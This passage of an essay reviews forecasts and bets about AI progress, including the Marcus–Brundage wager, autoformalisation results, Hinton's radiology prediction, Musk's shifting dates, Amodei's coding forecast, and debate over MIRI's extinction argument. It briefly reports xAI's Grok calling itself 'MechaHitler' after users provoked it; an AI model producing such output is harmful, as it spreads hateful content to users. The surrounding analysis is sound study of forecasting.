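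But Thurston's view doesn't support the claim that AI has failed to prove the hypothesis. He separated knowing that a theorem is true from understanding why, and he treated the computer's work on the four-colour theorem as showing that it was true. De Toffoli and Duede make understanding part of the definition of a proof, a step that needs its own defence. Litt had rejected any such requirement before the results. He told Epoch AI that the computer proofs of the four-colour theorem and of Kepler's conjecture about packing spheres were "inhuman", and that mathematicians should "prove things by any means necessary".

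In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis explains why theorems and understanding seemed inseparable for so long. Mathematicians earned jobs and prizes by proving hard theorems, although much of the valuable work was finding the right definitions and concepts. This was fair because a person could seldom solve a famous conjecture without inventing new concepts, so a solution was reliable evidence of a new idea. Bessis writes that it no longer is, because AI can supply the theorem without the concepts.

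Bessis's argument is about construct validity. Solving a conjecture was a good test of insight in people, but it may be a poor test for machines, as may exams written for people. He said so in advance, so it is a fair reason to draw limited conclusions from the Riemann proof. The argument is also awkward for mathematicians, because by his account they had long rewarded theorems over explanation. He quotes G. H. Hardy, who thought exposition was "work for second-rate minds".

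Whether this proof contains new concepts is an open but answerable question. Litt had listed the signs he would look for: an interesting new definition, a new technique, the beginnings of a theory, or a good conjecture. Alpöge's letter describes new ideas and credits Claude with at least one surprising step, but he is a participant. Williams reports that the proof is too long and too rough for anyone else to judge yet. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract its ideas and rebuild them in a form they can explain.

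## What have the bets and checklists on general ability settled?

A single feat doesn't show what else a system can do. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, compared the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's win at chess, which "didn't generalize to all that much else". One way to address this objection is to name a range of tasks in advance and count how many AI can do. Marcus has drawn up several such lists and bet money on one of them.

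### Eight tasks out of ten

Marcus's opponent is Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months before the bet. They published their terms on 30 December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

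A panel that both men accept will decide the outcome, and it can consult anyone and take months to rule. The panel must judge whether each task is feasible with modest resources, for which the terms suggest $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can count even if nobody has built a system to do it. Ten completely separate systems would not count, though some tailoring to each task is allowed.

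Unlike the parties to Caplan's and Litt's bets, Marcus and Brundage say what a win would mean. They agree that eight successes would be "strong evidence for the G (General) in Artificial General Intelligence", but they don't say what seven would mean.

The odds are weak evidence of what either man believes. Brundage risks ten times what he stands to win, so the bet favours him only if the chance of eight successes is above 10/11, or about 91%. Below that, it favours Marcus, who could therefore have accepted while thinking he would probably lose. An update to the terms includes a warning not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Brundage's confidence is also hard to infer from the stakes, because each man promised to donate his sum whoever wins, and the result affects only the choice of charities.

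### Where the tasks came from

In 2022 Elon Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence by 2029. Marcus replied with an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider about AGI*, which adapted a list he had written with Ernest Davis. It named five things AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- Watch a film and say accurately what is going on
- Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
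- Work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- Convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Marcus offered to bet Musk $100,000 that AI would not manage three of the five tasks. Within days, the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa and others added to the stake, and *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) made the larger offer public. Musk did not accept it.

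In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. This time Marcus offered a $1 million bet in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* and listed 14 things he doubted AI would do by then. He thought Musk's claim was so strong that AI failing at any one of them would refute it.

The bet with Brundage takes seven tasks from the 2024 list and adds the novel, coding and proof tasks from 2022. It leaves out the 2022 cooking task and seven physical tasks from 2024, such as driving somewhere unfamiliar, cleaning a stranger's house and babysitting. The two men agreed to exclude these because they did not want the result to depend on advances in hardware, and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. Eight successes would therefore be evidence of general ability only at non-physical tasks.

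The required share of successes also rose, from three out of five to eight out of ten. AI could meet the 2022 condition with just the novel, the code and the proofs. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. Forecasters on a related question gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would come before 2030. So forecasters could expect Marcus to win this bet and still think he would have lost the earlier one.

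In June 2024 Marcus tightened the terms of his 2022 letter by adding a clarification that a single system had to do all three tasks. The change now matters less than it might have, since the leading models each read novels, write code and formalise proofs.

### The ten tasks in December 2026

| Task, shortened | Level the bet assigns | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, its jokes and its twists | Ordinary adult | Open |
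| 2. Answer questions about a new novel | Ordinary adult | Perhaps met |
| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries without inventions | Ordinary adult | Open |
| 4. Learn almost any new video game within hours | Ordinary adult | Partly met |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Expert | Open |
| 6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Expert | Size reached, reliability in doubt |
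| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Best humans | Open, with some evidence against |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Best humans | Open, with some evidence against |
| 9. Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | Best humans | Major results, but with human guidance |
| 10. Convert proofs into checkable form | Best humans | Close |

Converting proofs is the task AI is closest to completing, although the bet places it among the four hardest. Marcus and Brundage softened the original wording, "arbitrary proofs", after Daniel Litt raised concerns about it and discussed it with Davis. The judges would now test an AI on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and it would have to succeed on all of them. The papers may use only theorems and definitions that are in existing formal libraries, or that a limited number of extra pages can connect to them. In the terms, that number is still to be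 announced.

By October 2026 the mathematician Scott Armstrong was doing this kind of work routinely. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) describes seven projects that he and his collaborators finished in two or three weeks. One was a 145-page paper of his own, which took about 36 hours. His agents run on $200 subscriptions, so the cost is far below the bet's allowance. In November, *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, 2026) gave prompts for formalizing any paper under 150 pages that needs nothing beyond Lean's shared library. That is close to the kind of paper the softened task allows.

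The study closest to the test itself also used 20 papers. In *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents converted each paper into Lean, and all 20 conversions compiled with no gaps in the proofs. Four experts then compared the 494 formal statements with the originals and found 21 that did not match. In one example, an agent had assumed key facts that the paper proves. Lean cannot catch this error, because the conclusion follows from the assumption.

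Only 13 of the 20 papers had no such mistake, and all 20 came from one field, mathematical optimisation. A perfect score is a severe requirement. If a system converts each paper correctly 65% of the time, as here, and the papers are independent, it has about a 1 in 5,500 chance of getting 20 in a row. To have even a 50% chance, it would need a success rate of 96.6% per paper. The experts later repaired all the mistakes, but the terms of the bet leave unclear whether any of the ten person-weeks could be spent on repairs.

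Softening the task may have removed much of its difficulty, because the softened version mostly avoids papers that need definitions and lemmas missing from the library. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested leading models on 341 formalisation tasks and found that success depended less on the area of mathematics than on whether a model could build the missing definitions and lemmas.

A count of converted papers cannot settle the matter, as Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, the largest collection so far, shows. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026), the collection held 27,939 papers in early December, but some of its proofs assume known theorems as axioms because nobody has formalised those theorems yet. Google DeepMind also warns that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the papers.

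Writing bug-free code is a harder condition to meet because ordinary software rarely has a checker as strict as Lean. In 2026, AI agents have written an imperfect web browser and an imperfect C compiler, each of which would take a person weeks or months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on some software tasks that take people years, provided the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. For 90% reliability, it predicted a limit of hours or days. The bet requires reliable, bug-free code, so the 90% figure matters more. Few human programmers meet a literal bug-free standard at that length.

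For video games, the best evidence is GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with one of the two harnesses, but those games are small grid puzzles, and the bet covers "almost any" game. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports on commercial games. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps, and Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours. Both games are old, and many guides to them are online. In *Slay the Spire 2*, a newer card game, agents using a harness built for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. Six wins might count as mastering the basics, which is all the task requires, but the game-specific harness makes them weaker evidence that the agents could learn any game.

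The film and the novel have to be new, so that a model cannot rely on reviews. In February 2024 Google showed Gemini 1.5 Pro answering questions about a 44-minute silent film by Buster Keaton, but people had been writing about that film for a century. At the end of 2025, Taylor judged in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, that AI could "perhaps" pass the reading task, but did not describe a test.

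Obituaries and legal briefs must be well written and contain nothing made up. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. A program that looks up every citation would catch an invented case, and the bet's allowance for tailoring might permit one, but the panel would still have to decide whether the argument is persuasive. Marcus and Brundage later specified that the obituaries should match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality. This gives the panel examples to compare them with, but the comparison is still a matter of taste.

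The books and screenplays depend even more on who judges them. Prize juries disagree about which books deserve a Pulitzer, so two reasonable panels could disagree about the same AI novel. The limited evidence available points against AI. In August 2026, Planned Obsolescence remarked that AI agents still wrote poorly, and found no clear case of AI making even a coherent four-minute film with two characters from a one-paragraph prompt. But a bad film can come from a good script, so the lack of such films is weak evidence about screenplays.

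Whether AI has made a Nobel-calibre discovery depends on the phrase "with little or no human involvement". Marcus argues that current AI could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis without Alpöge. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) agrees that people still set the agenda and supply the first strategies, though it is far more enthusiastic about that month's results. The proof that a fluid's flow can break down raises a different problem, because OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computing for it, 15 times the bet's suggested allowance.

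Marcus also complained that such a long proof was not elegant. Four days later, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic had used Claude to cut the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof's length is therefore a weak reason to discount the result, and the human guidance is a much better one.

### Marcus's forecast for 2025

In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, written just after he made the bet, Marcus predicted with high confidence that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. He added that he would not be shocked if none were reliably solved. A year later, both Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, and Taylor counted the forecast as correct.

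This was a fair success, but it tells us little about who will win the bet. Brundage had never said that AI would do five of the tasks by 2025, and Taylor quotes him that year as still expecting "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027. Nobody who made or checked the forecast published a score for each task. The missing scores did not matter much when the count was clearly below five, but they will if the count in 2027 is seven or eight.

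### Barnett on both sides

Matthew Barnett has bet both for and against fast AI progress. He bet for it in his wager with Bryan Caplan about economics exams. When GPT-4 got its first A on Caplan's exams in March 2023, Barnett was more cautious than Caplan, even though he stood to gain. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett said that he had tried to mark as strictly as Caplan, that the A was not by a huge margin, and that he was not yet sure GPT-4 could win the bet. Caplan called GPT-4's result on his new exam in April "the real deal".

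In 2022, Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet on slow progress. They listed seven milestones and would lose if two were reached in time. Besides the MMLU score, the milestones included a score above 90% on the MATH benchmark of competition problems, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, a training run on a scale that would cost about $1 billion, and a robot that could unload a dishwasher at nearly human speed.

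Barnett conceded in less than a year. He did not think he had lost yet, but he expected to, and he said any win would probably be on a technicality. He preferred to pay immediately and did not ask Besiroglu to do the same, though Besiroglu later paid too. One of the winners accepted the money but reserved the right to return it if progress turned out to be slow.

The early concession looks right, since models passed 90% on MATH problems in 2024 and reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in 2025. But the milestones did not cover all of Barnett's doubts. In a 2025 forecast that Taylor reprints, he still did not expect US economic growth to exceed 15% in any year through 2029, or the share of Americans in the labour force to fall by more than half. Benchmark scores could rise very quickly without contradicting either prediction.

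### Etzioni's canaries and Kapor's bet

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, proposed early warnings that human-level AI was near, which he called canaries, in *MIT Technology Review* in February 2020. His examples included self-driving cars, AI doctors and AI that formulates its own learning problems. He ruled out games such as Go because people do most of the work of framing the problem for the machine. He also ruled out the Turing test because he thought passing it would mean human-level AI had already arrived.

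Self-driving cars have partly arrived, with driverless taxis now carrying paying passengers in a number of cities. Coding agents can set up and run machine-learning experiments, though people usually choose the goal. Chatbots answer medical questions but don't do a doctor's whole job. Etzioni set no threshold for any of these, so one reader can say that all three of his warning signs have appeared and another that none has. His view that passing the Turing test would mean human-level AI has held up less well, since GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025 and few people concluded that it had reached that level.

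Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, and Ray Kurzweil had agreed on a much harder version in 2002. Kapor bet $10,000 that no computer would pass by 2029. Three judges each interview a computer and three people, spending two hours with each. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat those of at least two of the people.

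Interviews of that length may make a large difference. Even in Jones and Bergen's experiment, Llama 3.1 fooled fewer of the online interrogators in fifteen minutes than in five. Kapor had also explained in advance that he thought long questioning would expose a machine that had no body and had not lived a human life. A pass under these rules would therefore count against his reason as well as lose him the bet, so the bet tests his view better than the Olympiad tested Barnett's.

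### How the threshold decides the winner

Barnett and Besiroglu could lose their bet even if they were right to doubt most of the seven milestones, because they lose if two are met in time. If each milestone had only a 20% chance of being met in time, independent of the others, the chance of at least two being met would be 1 − 0.8⁷ − 7 × 0.2 × 0.8⁶, or about 42%.

Brundage has the opposite problem. If AI has a 70% chance of doing each of his ten tasks, again independently, it would do seven on average but have only a 38% chance of doing at least eight. To justify ten-to-one odds, he would need to give each task about an 89% chance. These figures are only a guide, because real tasks are not independent and one better model may manage several at once.

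The mix of tasks raises the bar further. If the panel rejects the books, the screenplays and the discoveries, Brundage loses even if AI does everything else on the list. Marcus would then win even though AI could follow films, write sound legal briefs and large programs, and formalise research papers, all of which he had doubted it would soon do. The judges have to decide only whether AI reached eight, but a separate ruling on each task would show how much of Brundage's claim came true.

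## Did those who expected fast progress say what would prove them wrong?

People who expect fast progress in AI often predict when something will happen without saying what they would believe if it didn't. Herbert Simon did this in 1957, and many others have done it since 2016. When such a forecast fails, the forecaster can admit the mistake, set a new date, or say that the forecast meant something else.

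### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won the Nobel Prize in physics, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that it might take ten. The New Republic quotes only the five-year forecast. A forum post, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, took his remarks to mean that by November 2026 AI should be able to replace radiologists completely, setting aside any legal requirement for a trained physician.

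Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete has not come true. The Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The economist Joshua Gans notes that US radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, adds that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technicians. This is weaker evidence, because technicians operate the scanners and Hinton's forecast was about the doctors who interpret the images.

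In May 2025, Hinton conceded that he had spoken too broadly and was wrong about the timing, but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had meant only image analysis. Gans separates the prediction about diagnosis from the advice to stop training radiologists. Diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, so AI could take it over without replacing radiologists.

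The narrower claim also failed to come true within five years. Gans reports that in 2025 most radiology models could still detect only one condition in one type of image. Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026) reports that *Science* published work on a general medical-imaging model from Alibaba in September 2026. That model may remove the limit, but it would still have to outperform radiologists to prove Hinton right.

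His advice also makes little sense if he meant only image analysis. American radiologists train for at least five years after medical school, so anyone who started in 2016 would have qualified no earlier than the end of his five-year forecast. Stopping the training would have been reasonable only if the whole job was about to disappear. Hinton seemed to think so at the time, since he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down (recalled in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

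### Musk's changing dates

In March 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year". Taylor judged this "mostly false", though AI's uneven abilities made the prediction hard to grade. Musk had previously given a later date, 2029, as Morris (2024) notes in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*.

Musk has since moved the date back several times. The table adds later statements from Taylor's list, *Musk Predicts AI Will Outpace Human Intelligence by 2026* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026), and *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026).

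| When Musk said it | What he expected | Date he gave |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2024 | "Full" artificial general intelligence | 2029 |
| March 2024 | AI "smarter than any single human" | 2025 |
| 2025 | AI "smarter than any human at anything" | 2025, or 2026 "for sure" |
| January 2026 | AI "smarter than any human" | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| August 2026 | AI superhuman at "anything digital" | End of 2027 |
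| September 2026 | AI better than people in every field | End of 2027 or 2028 |

Marcus complains that Musk "quietly" pushed back the date, which fairly describes most of the entries in the table. But the August forecast also narrowed the claim by leaving out physical work. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against it, as he had in 2024, and says Musk answered neither offer.

In December 2015, Musk expected self-driving cars to reach "complete autonomy" in about two years. In April 2019 he said that "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road". Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and began to remove the monitors in January 2026. By 4 December 2026 it had registered 1,958 driverless vehicles in Texas, about 0.2% of the million he had predicted for 2020.

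Elon Musk has occasionally admitted that his forecasts have been wrong. In July 2023 he predicted better-than-human driving by the end of that year and added, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time." Investors sued Tesla over his timelines, but a judge dismissed the case in 2024 after the company's lawyers argued that the statements were "corporate puffery", meaning vague optimism. If that reading is right, the statements that come true shouldn't count as successful forecasts.

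### Ninety percent of whose code?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a forecast with a much shorter deadline. According to the transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said "I think we'll be there in three to six months", referring to a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added that AI "may" be writing essentially all of it within twelve months. He did not say whose code he meant or how to count it.

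When the six months were up, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast, and it gave an F. Amodei disagreed, telling Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, in October that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly".

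Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* generously assumed that the claim was only about Anthropic. It estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that staff merged into shared projects. Including scripts that are run once and thrown away might bring the share close to 90%, but few people would understand the forecast that way. The post interprets Amodei as giving his forecast a 65% chance of coming true within six months, and so a 35% chance of missing. Someone who had given a miss 70% would have earned one bit of credit against him.

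In February 2026 Amodei defended the forecast again, telling Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that it "happened, at least at some places". He called 90% of lines of code "a very weak criterion" and said people had wrongly taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He had guarded against that misreading in March 2025 by saying that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure. But he added "at some places" only after the deadline. If Anthropic as a whole had reached 90% by February, that was eleven months after the forecast, within the nine to fifteen months that Redwood Research had expected.

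Patel also asked why all this code had not produced a visible boom in new software, and suggested that people blame slow adoption whenever a model can't do something. Amodei answered that adoption is slower than progress in the models but faster than for any earlier technology. In Lakatos's terms, this is an auxiliary assumption that yields its own prediction. Amodei's evidence was Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. This growth shows that customers are buying the models quickly, but it doesn't measure how much more software they produce.

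Taylor quotes a bigger forecast, now nearly due, in which Anthropic expects AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. In 2025 Redwood Research worried that the company would be slow to admit it if the forecast failed. Amodei's own forecast in March 2025 was less exact. He was 70–80% confident of such systems within two, three or "maybe four" years, so he could still be right in 2029.

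### General AI by the end of 2025

Victor Taelin, a programmer who runs the company HOC, offered in 2024 to bet up to $100,000 that HOC would have artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant such as Lean as competently as he could. Taylor marks the forecast as false and records Taelin's new forecast that AGI would "more likely than not" come in 2026.

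Claude can write very long proofs in Lean, so other companies' systems have probably met his definition by now. Most people would expect more from a general intelligence, so his definition was easy to check but didn't fit the term well.

Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. This was also wrong, but OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof only nine months after the deadline. Litt, who expected no AI to solve such a problem on its own within ten years, was further off, a difference that is lost when forecasts are scored only as true or false.

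Most of the forecasts for 2025 that Taylor graded overestimated AI. But Taylor points out that people who make striking forecasts about the next year or two are more likely than others to expect fast progress, so the list may not represent AI forecasters in general.

### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded themselves

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate programming and then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. It contained many dated predictions, and in early 2026 the authors graded those for 2025.

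They calculated how fast everything they could measure, such as benchmark scores, revenue and computing power, had progressed compared with the scenario. A score of 100% would mean progress was exactly on schedule, and 50% would mean it was half as fast. Their overall figure was about 65%, although the mean score for the individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less central.

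The dates depend heavily on which average is used. In the scenario, the rise from automated programming to superintelligence spans 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, it would end about a year earlier. The forecasters expected growth in computing and research staff to slow, so they settled on mid-2028 to mid-2030.

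They judged most of their unmeasured predictions to be on schedule. Because they were grading their own work, the problems they conceded are more informative than the successes they claimed. They had predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but found that its lead was at most two months. They also admitted that one prediction, about how companies write rules for their models' behaviour, had been easy because it was already true when they published it.

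One prediction was that AI systems would no longer cause public incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. A footnote, written before the incident described here, excluded behaviour that users had deliberately provoked. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", partly because users had provoked it. The authors called this a potential counterexample and left open whether the prediction had failed.

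Kokotajlo and Lifland lengthened their timelines during 2025. In April they had given 2028 as a rough median for a superhuman programmer. By early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Like Musk, they moved their dates back, but they published their method, scores and reasons. The grading covers only 2025, so it doesn't account for the mathematical results of 2026.

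### What would count against scaling?

Many of these forecasts rest on a belief in scaling, which has a precise version and a looser one. In 2020 Amodei, then at OpenAI, and his colleagues published "scaling laws" for language models. They measured a model's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts text, and found that it fell smoothly as training computation *C* increased:

loss ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

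Ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Researchers can test this by training a larger model, but they cannot tell from a lower loss which abilities that model will have. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) also acknowledged that the loss must eventually stop falling because text is never fully predictable.

The looser version, the scaling hypothesis, is about abilities. Amodei explains it in the Council on Foreign Relations transcript as the idea that AI systems trained with more computation and data, using fairly simple algorithms, "get better at all kinds of cognitive tasks". The interviewer asked whether it still held after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built a strong model cheaply. Amodei replied that DeepSeek was an example of the scaling laws, because the cost of a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year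 while companies' spending rose about tenfold.

Even if cheap models and expensive models both count as support for the hypothesis, on Amodei's figures it would clearly fail if companies kept spending ten times as much and their models did not improve. He came close to saying this when he admitted that the technology might stop where it was and that people would then "spend the next ten years laughing at me".

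Since 2024, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, tools and extra computation at the time a model answers. In 2026, Patel asked what the scaling hypothesis now was and pointed out that reinforcement learning had no publicly known scaling law. Critics can say that advocates of scaling changed their claim. Advocates had promised that larger text predictors would learn to reason, and when a different kind of training produced better results, they called that scaling too.

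Amodei says he has made the same claim since 2017, when he wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He recalls listing seven things that matter: computation, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, training time, a training goal that keeps working at larger scales, and two ways of keeping training stable. The goal could be to predict text or, as in reinforcement learning, to complete a task. He adds that scores on mathematics contests now rise steadily with the logarithm of time spent on reinforcement learning.

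His account is plausible for reinforcement learning, since systems such as AlphaGo had shown by 2017 what it could do. His account fits the other changes less well. His 2025 definition was about computation used to train systems, whereas OpenAI's o3 raised its ARC score by using far more computation while answering.

Tools and memory are even harder to count as scaling. GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserved its reasoning. Amodei told Patel that "all the cleverness, all the techniques" matter little compared with his seven factors. The harness is a technique that mattered a great deal, though it may only have let the model use abilities it had gained from large-scale training.

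Some advocates of scaling have made forecasts that could turn out wrong, as Alexander did about embarrassing errors. Amodei told Patel there was a 90% chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His main doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. If AI masters programming and mathematics but still fails at those tasks in 2036, he will have been wrong about how far training on checkable tasks carries over to others. Marcus expects progress to be fastest where computers can check the answers, so hard-to-check tasks would be a good subject for a bet between him and Amodei.

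### Predictions before a catastrophe

Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Matthew Barnett objected in 2024 that they rarely make new predictions about what would happen before then, so their theory seems impossible to refute. He put the risk this century below 20%, while several people at MIRI seemed to put it above 80%. He argued that anyone so confident in a theory should be able to derive a prediction from it that others could check in time.

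Yudkowsky answers that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the steps towards it. Others defended this with examples. Nobody can say when a particular atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly do so within an hour. Similarly, the chess program Stockfish will beat any human player, even though nobody can predict its moves.

These examples show that Yudkowsky's principle is sometimes right, but they don't justify a theory that makes no earlier predictions. A physicist who knows the half-life can also predict that half of a large sample will decay in the first minute and three-quarters within two. People trust Stockfish to win because it has already won so many games. Barnett added that the chess comparison assumes AI will be a single opponent that wants to defeat humanity, which is what MIRI needs to prove.

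Yudkowsky has made some testable predictions, including his forecast about AI winning Olympiad gold. The outcome supported his view that AI could improve abruptly, but it wasn't evidence about whether AI would turn against people.

People also disagree about which systems count as evidence. Critics of MIRI say that it once expected AI to follow instructions in disastrously literal ways, and that helpful chatbots count against this. A defender replied that ChatGPT is evidence about superintelligence only if superintelligence turns out to resemble it. That position is consistent, but it means bad behaviour by today's models is no evidence for the theory either. Alex Turner, another AI researcher, argued more generally that if some observations have made people at MIRI more confident, some other observation should have made them less confident.

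Some warnings do have dates. In 2025 Miles Brundage wrote that AI capable of causing a very serious incident, with hundreds of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, seemed likely to arrive that year. Taylor judged this "likely false" for lack of strong evidence. The claim is hard to grade because a system could have the ability without anyone using it.

A further problem with betting on extinction is that you could not collect if you won. When Caplan and Yudkowsky made such a bet in 2017, Caplan therefore paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately. If unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. Yudkowsky said at the time that the bet did not necessarily express a firm forecast, so losing it would not commit him to changing his mind.

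## How often were goalposts moved, and when was it justified?

Nobody appears to have measured how often people in the AI debate move the goalposts. Researchers and bloggers have collected hundreds of predictions by many people and thousands of claims by one person, but they only recorded the dates people gave or scored whether the claims were true. To count moved goalposts, someone would have to compare what a speaker said before and after a result, and check whether the reason for any change was already on record.

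### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, searched for published predictions about AI and found 257 made between 1950 and 2012. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, and Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the results in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Armstrong used the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. If a forecaster dated only superintelligence or a partial AI, he used that date unchanged.

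Thirty-four of the 95 predictions put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, and the 15 that had already failed followed much the same pattern. This fits the old joke that AI is always twenty years away, but Armstrong and Sotala did not follow individuals over time, so their data can't show whether the same people kept postponing the date, as the joke implies. If one researcher says "twenty years" in 1970 and another says it in 2005, the expected date has moved by 35 years although neither has changed position.

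The database also gives outspoken forecasters a lot of weight. Many of the 67 computer scientists surveyed in 1972 expected a long wait, but the database appears to include the survey as a single prediction, so one confident individual counts as much as all 67.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and the roboticist Rodney Brooks therefore appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because the data were public.

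Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. Among people working on AGI, 54% of predictions were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The groups are small, but the differences suggest that the predicted date could also seem to move if journalists quoted AGI researchers one year and other AI researchers the next, even if no forecaster had changed their mind.

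### Scoring one person at a time

A record of one person's statements can show a change of position that is hard to see in a pooled database. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five well-known cases, including predictions by Dreyfus, Searle and Kurzweil. They judged each prediction by its original wording because people often remember their forecasts as better than they were, so they gave no weight to Dreyfus's later statement that he had never called AI's achievements impossible.

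This rule is sensible for claims that rest on memory, such as Aaronson's account of what he and his colleagues believed in 2006. But the original wording can also help a speaker. Dreyfus's main defence after Deep Blue's victory relied on a distinction between formal and everyday problems that he had already drawn in 1965.

Armstrong and colleagues also derived predictions from arguments that did not contain any. They inferred from the intuitions behind Searle's Chinese Room that a team building a machine from brain-like components should be more likely to pass the Turing test than a team programming an ordinary computer. GPT-4.5, which runs on conventional chips, has since passed a five-minute version of the test. Searle could have dismissed that result without moving the goalposts, because he had not made the prediction.

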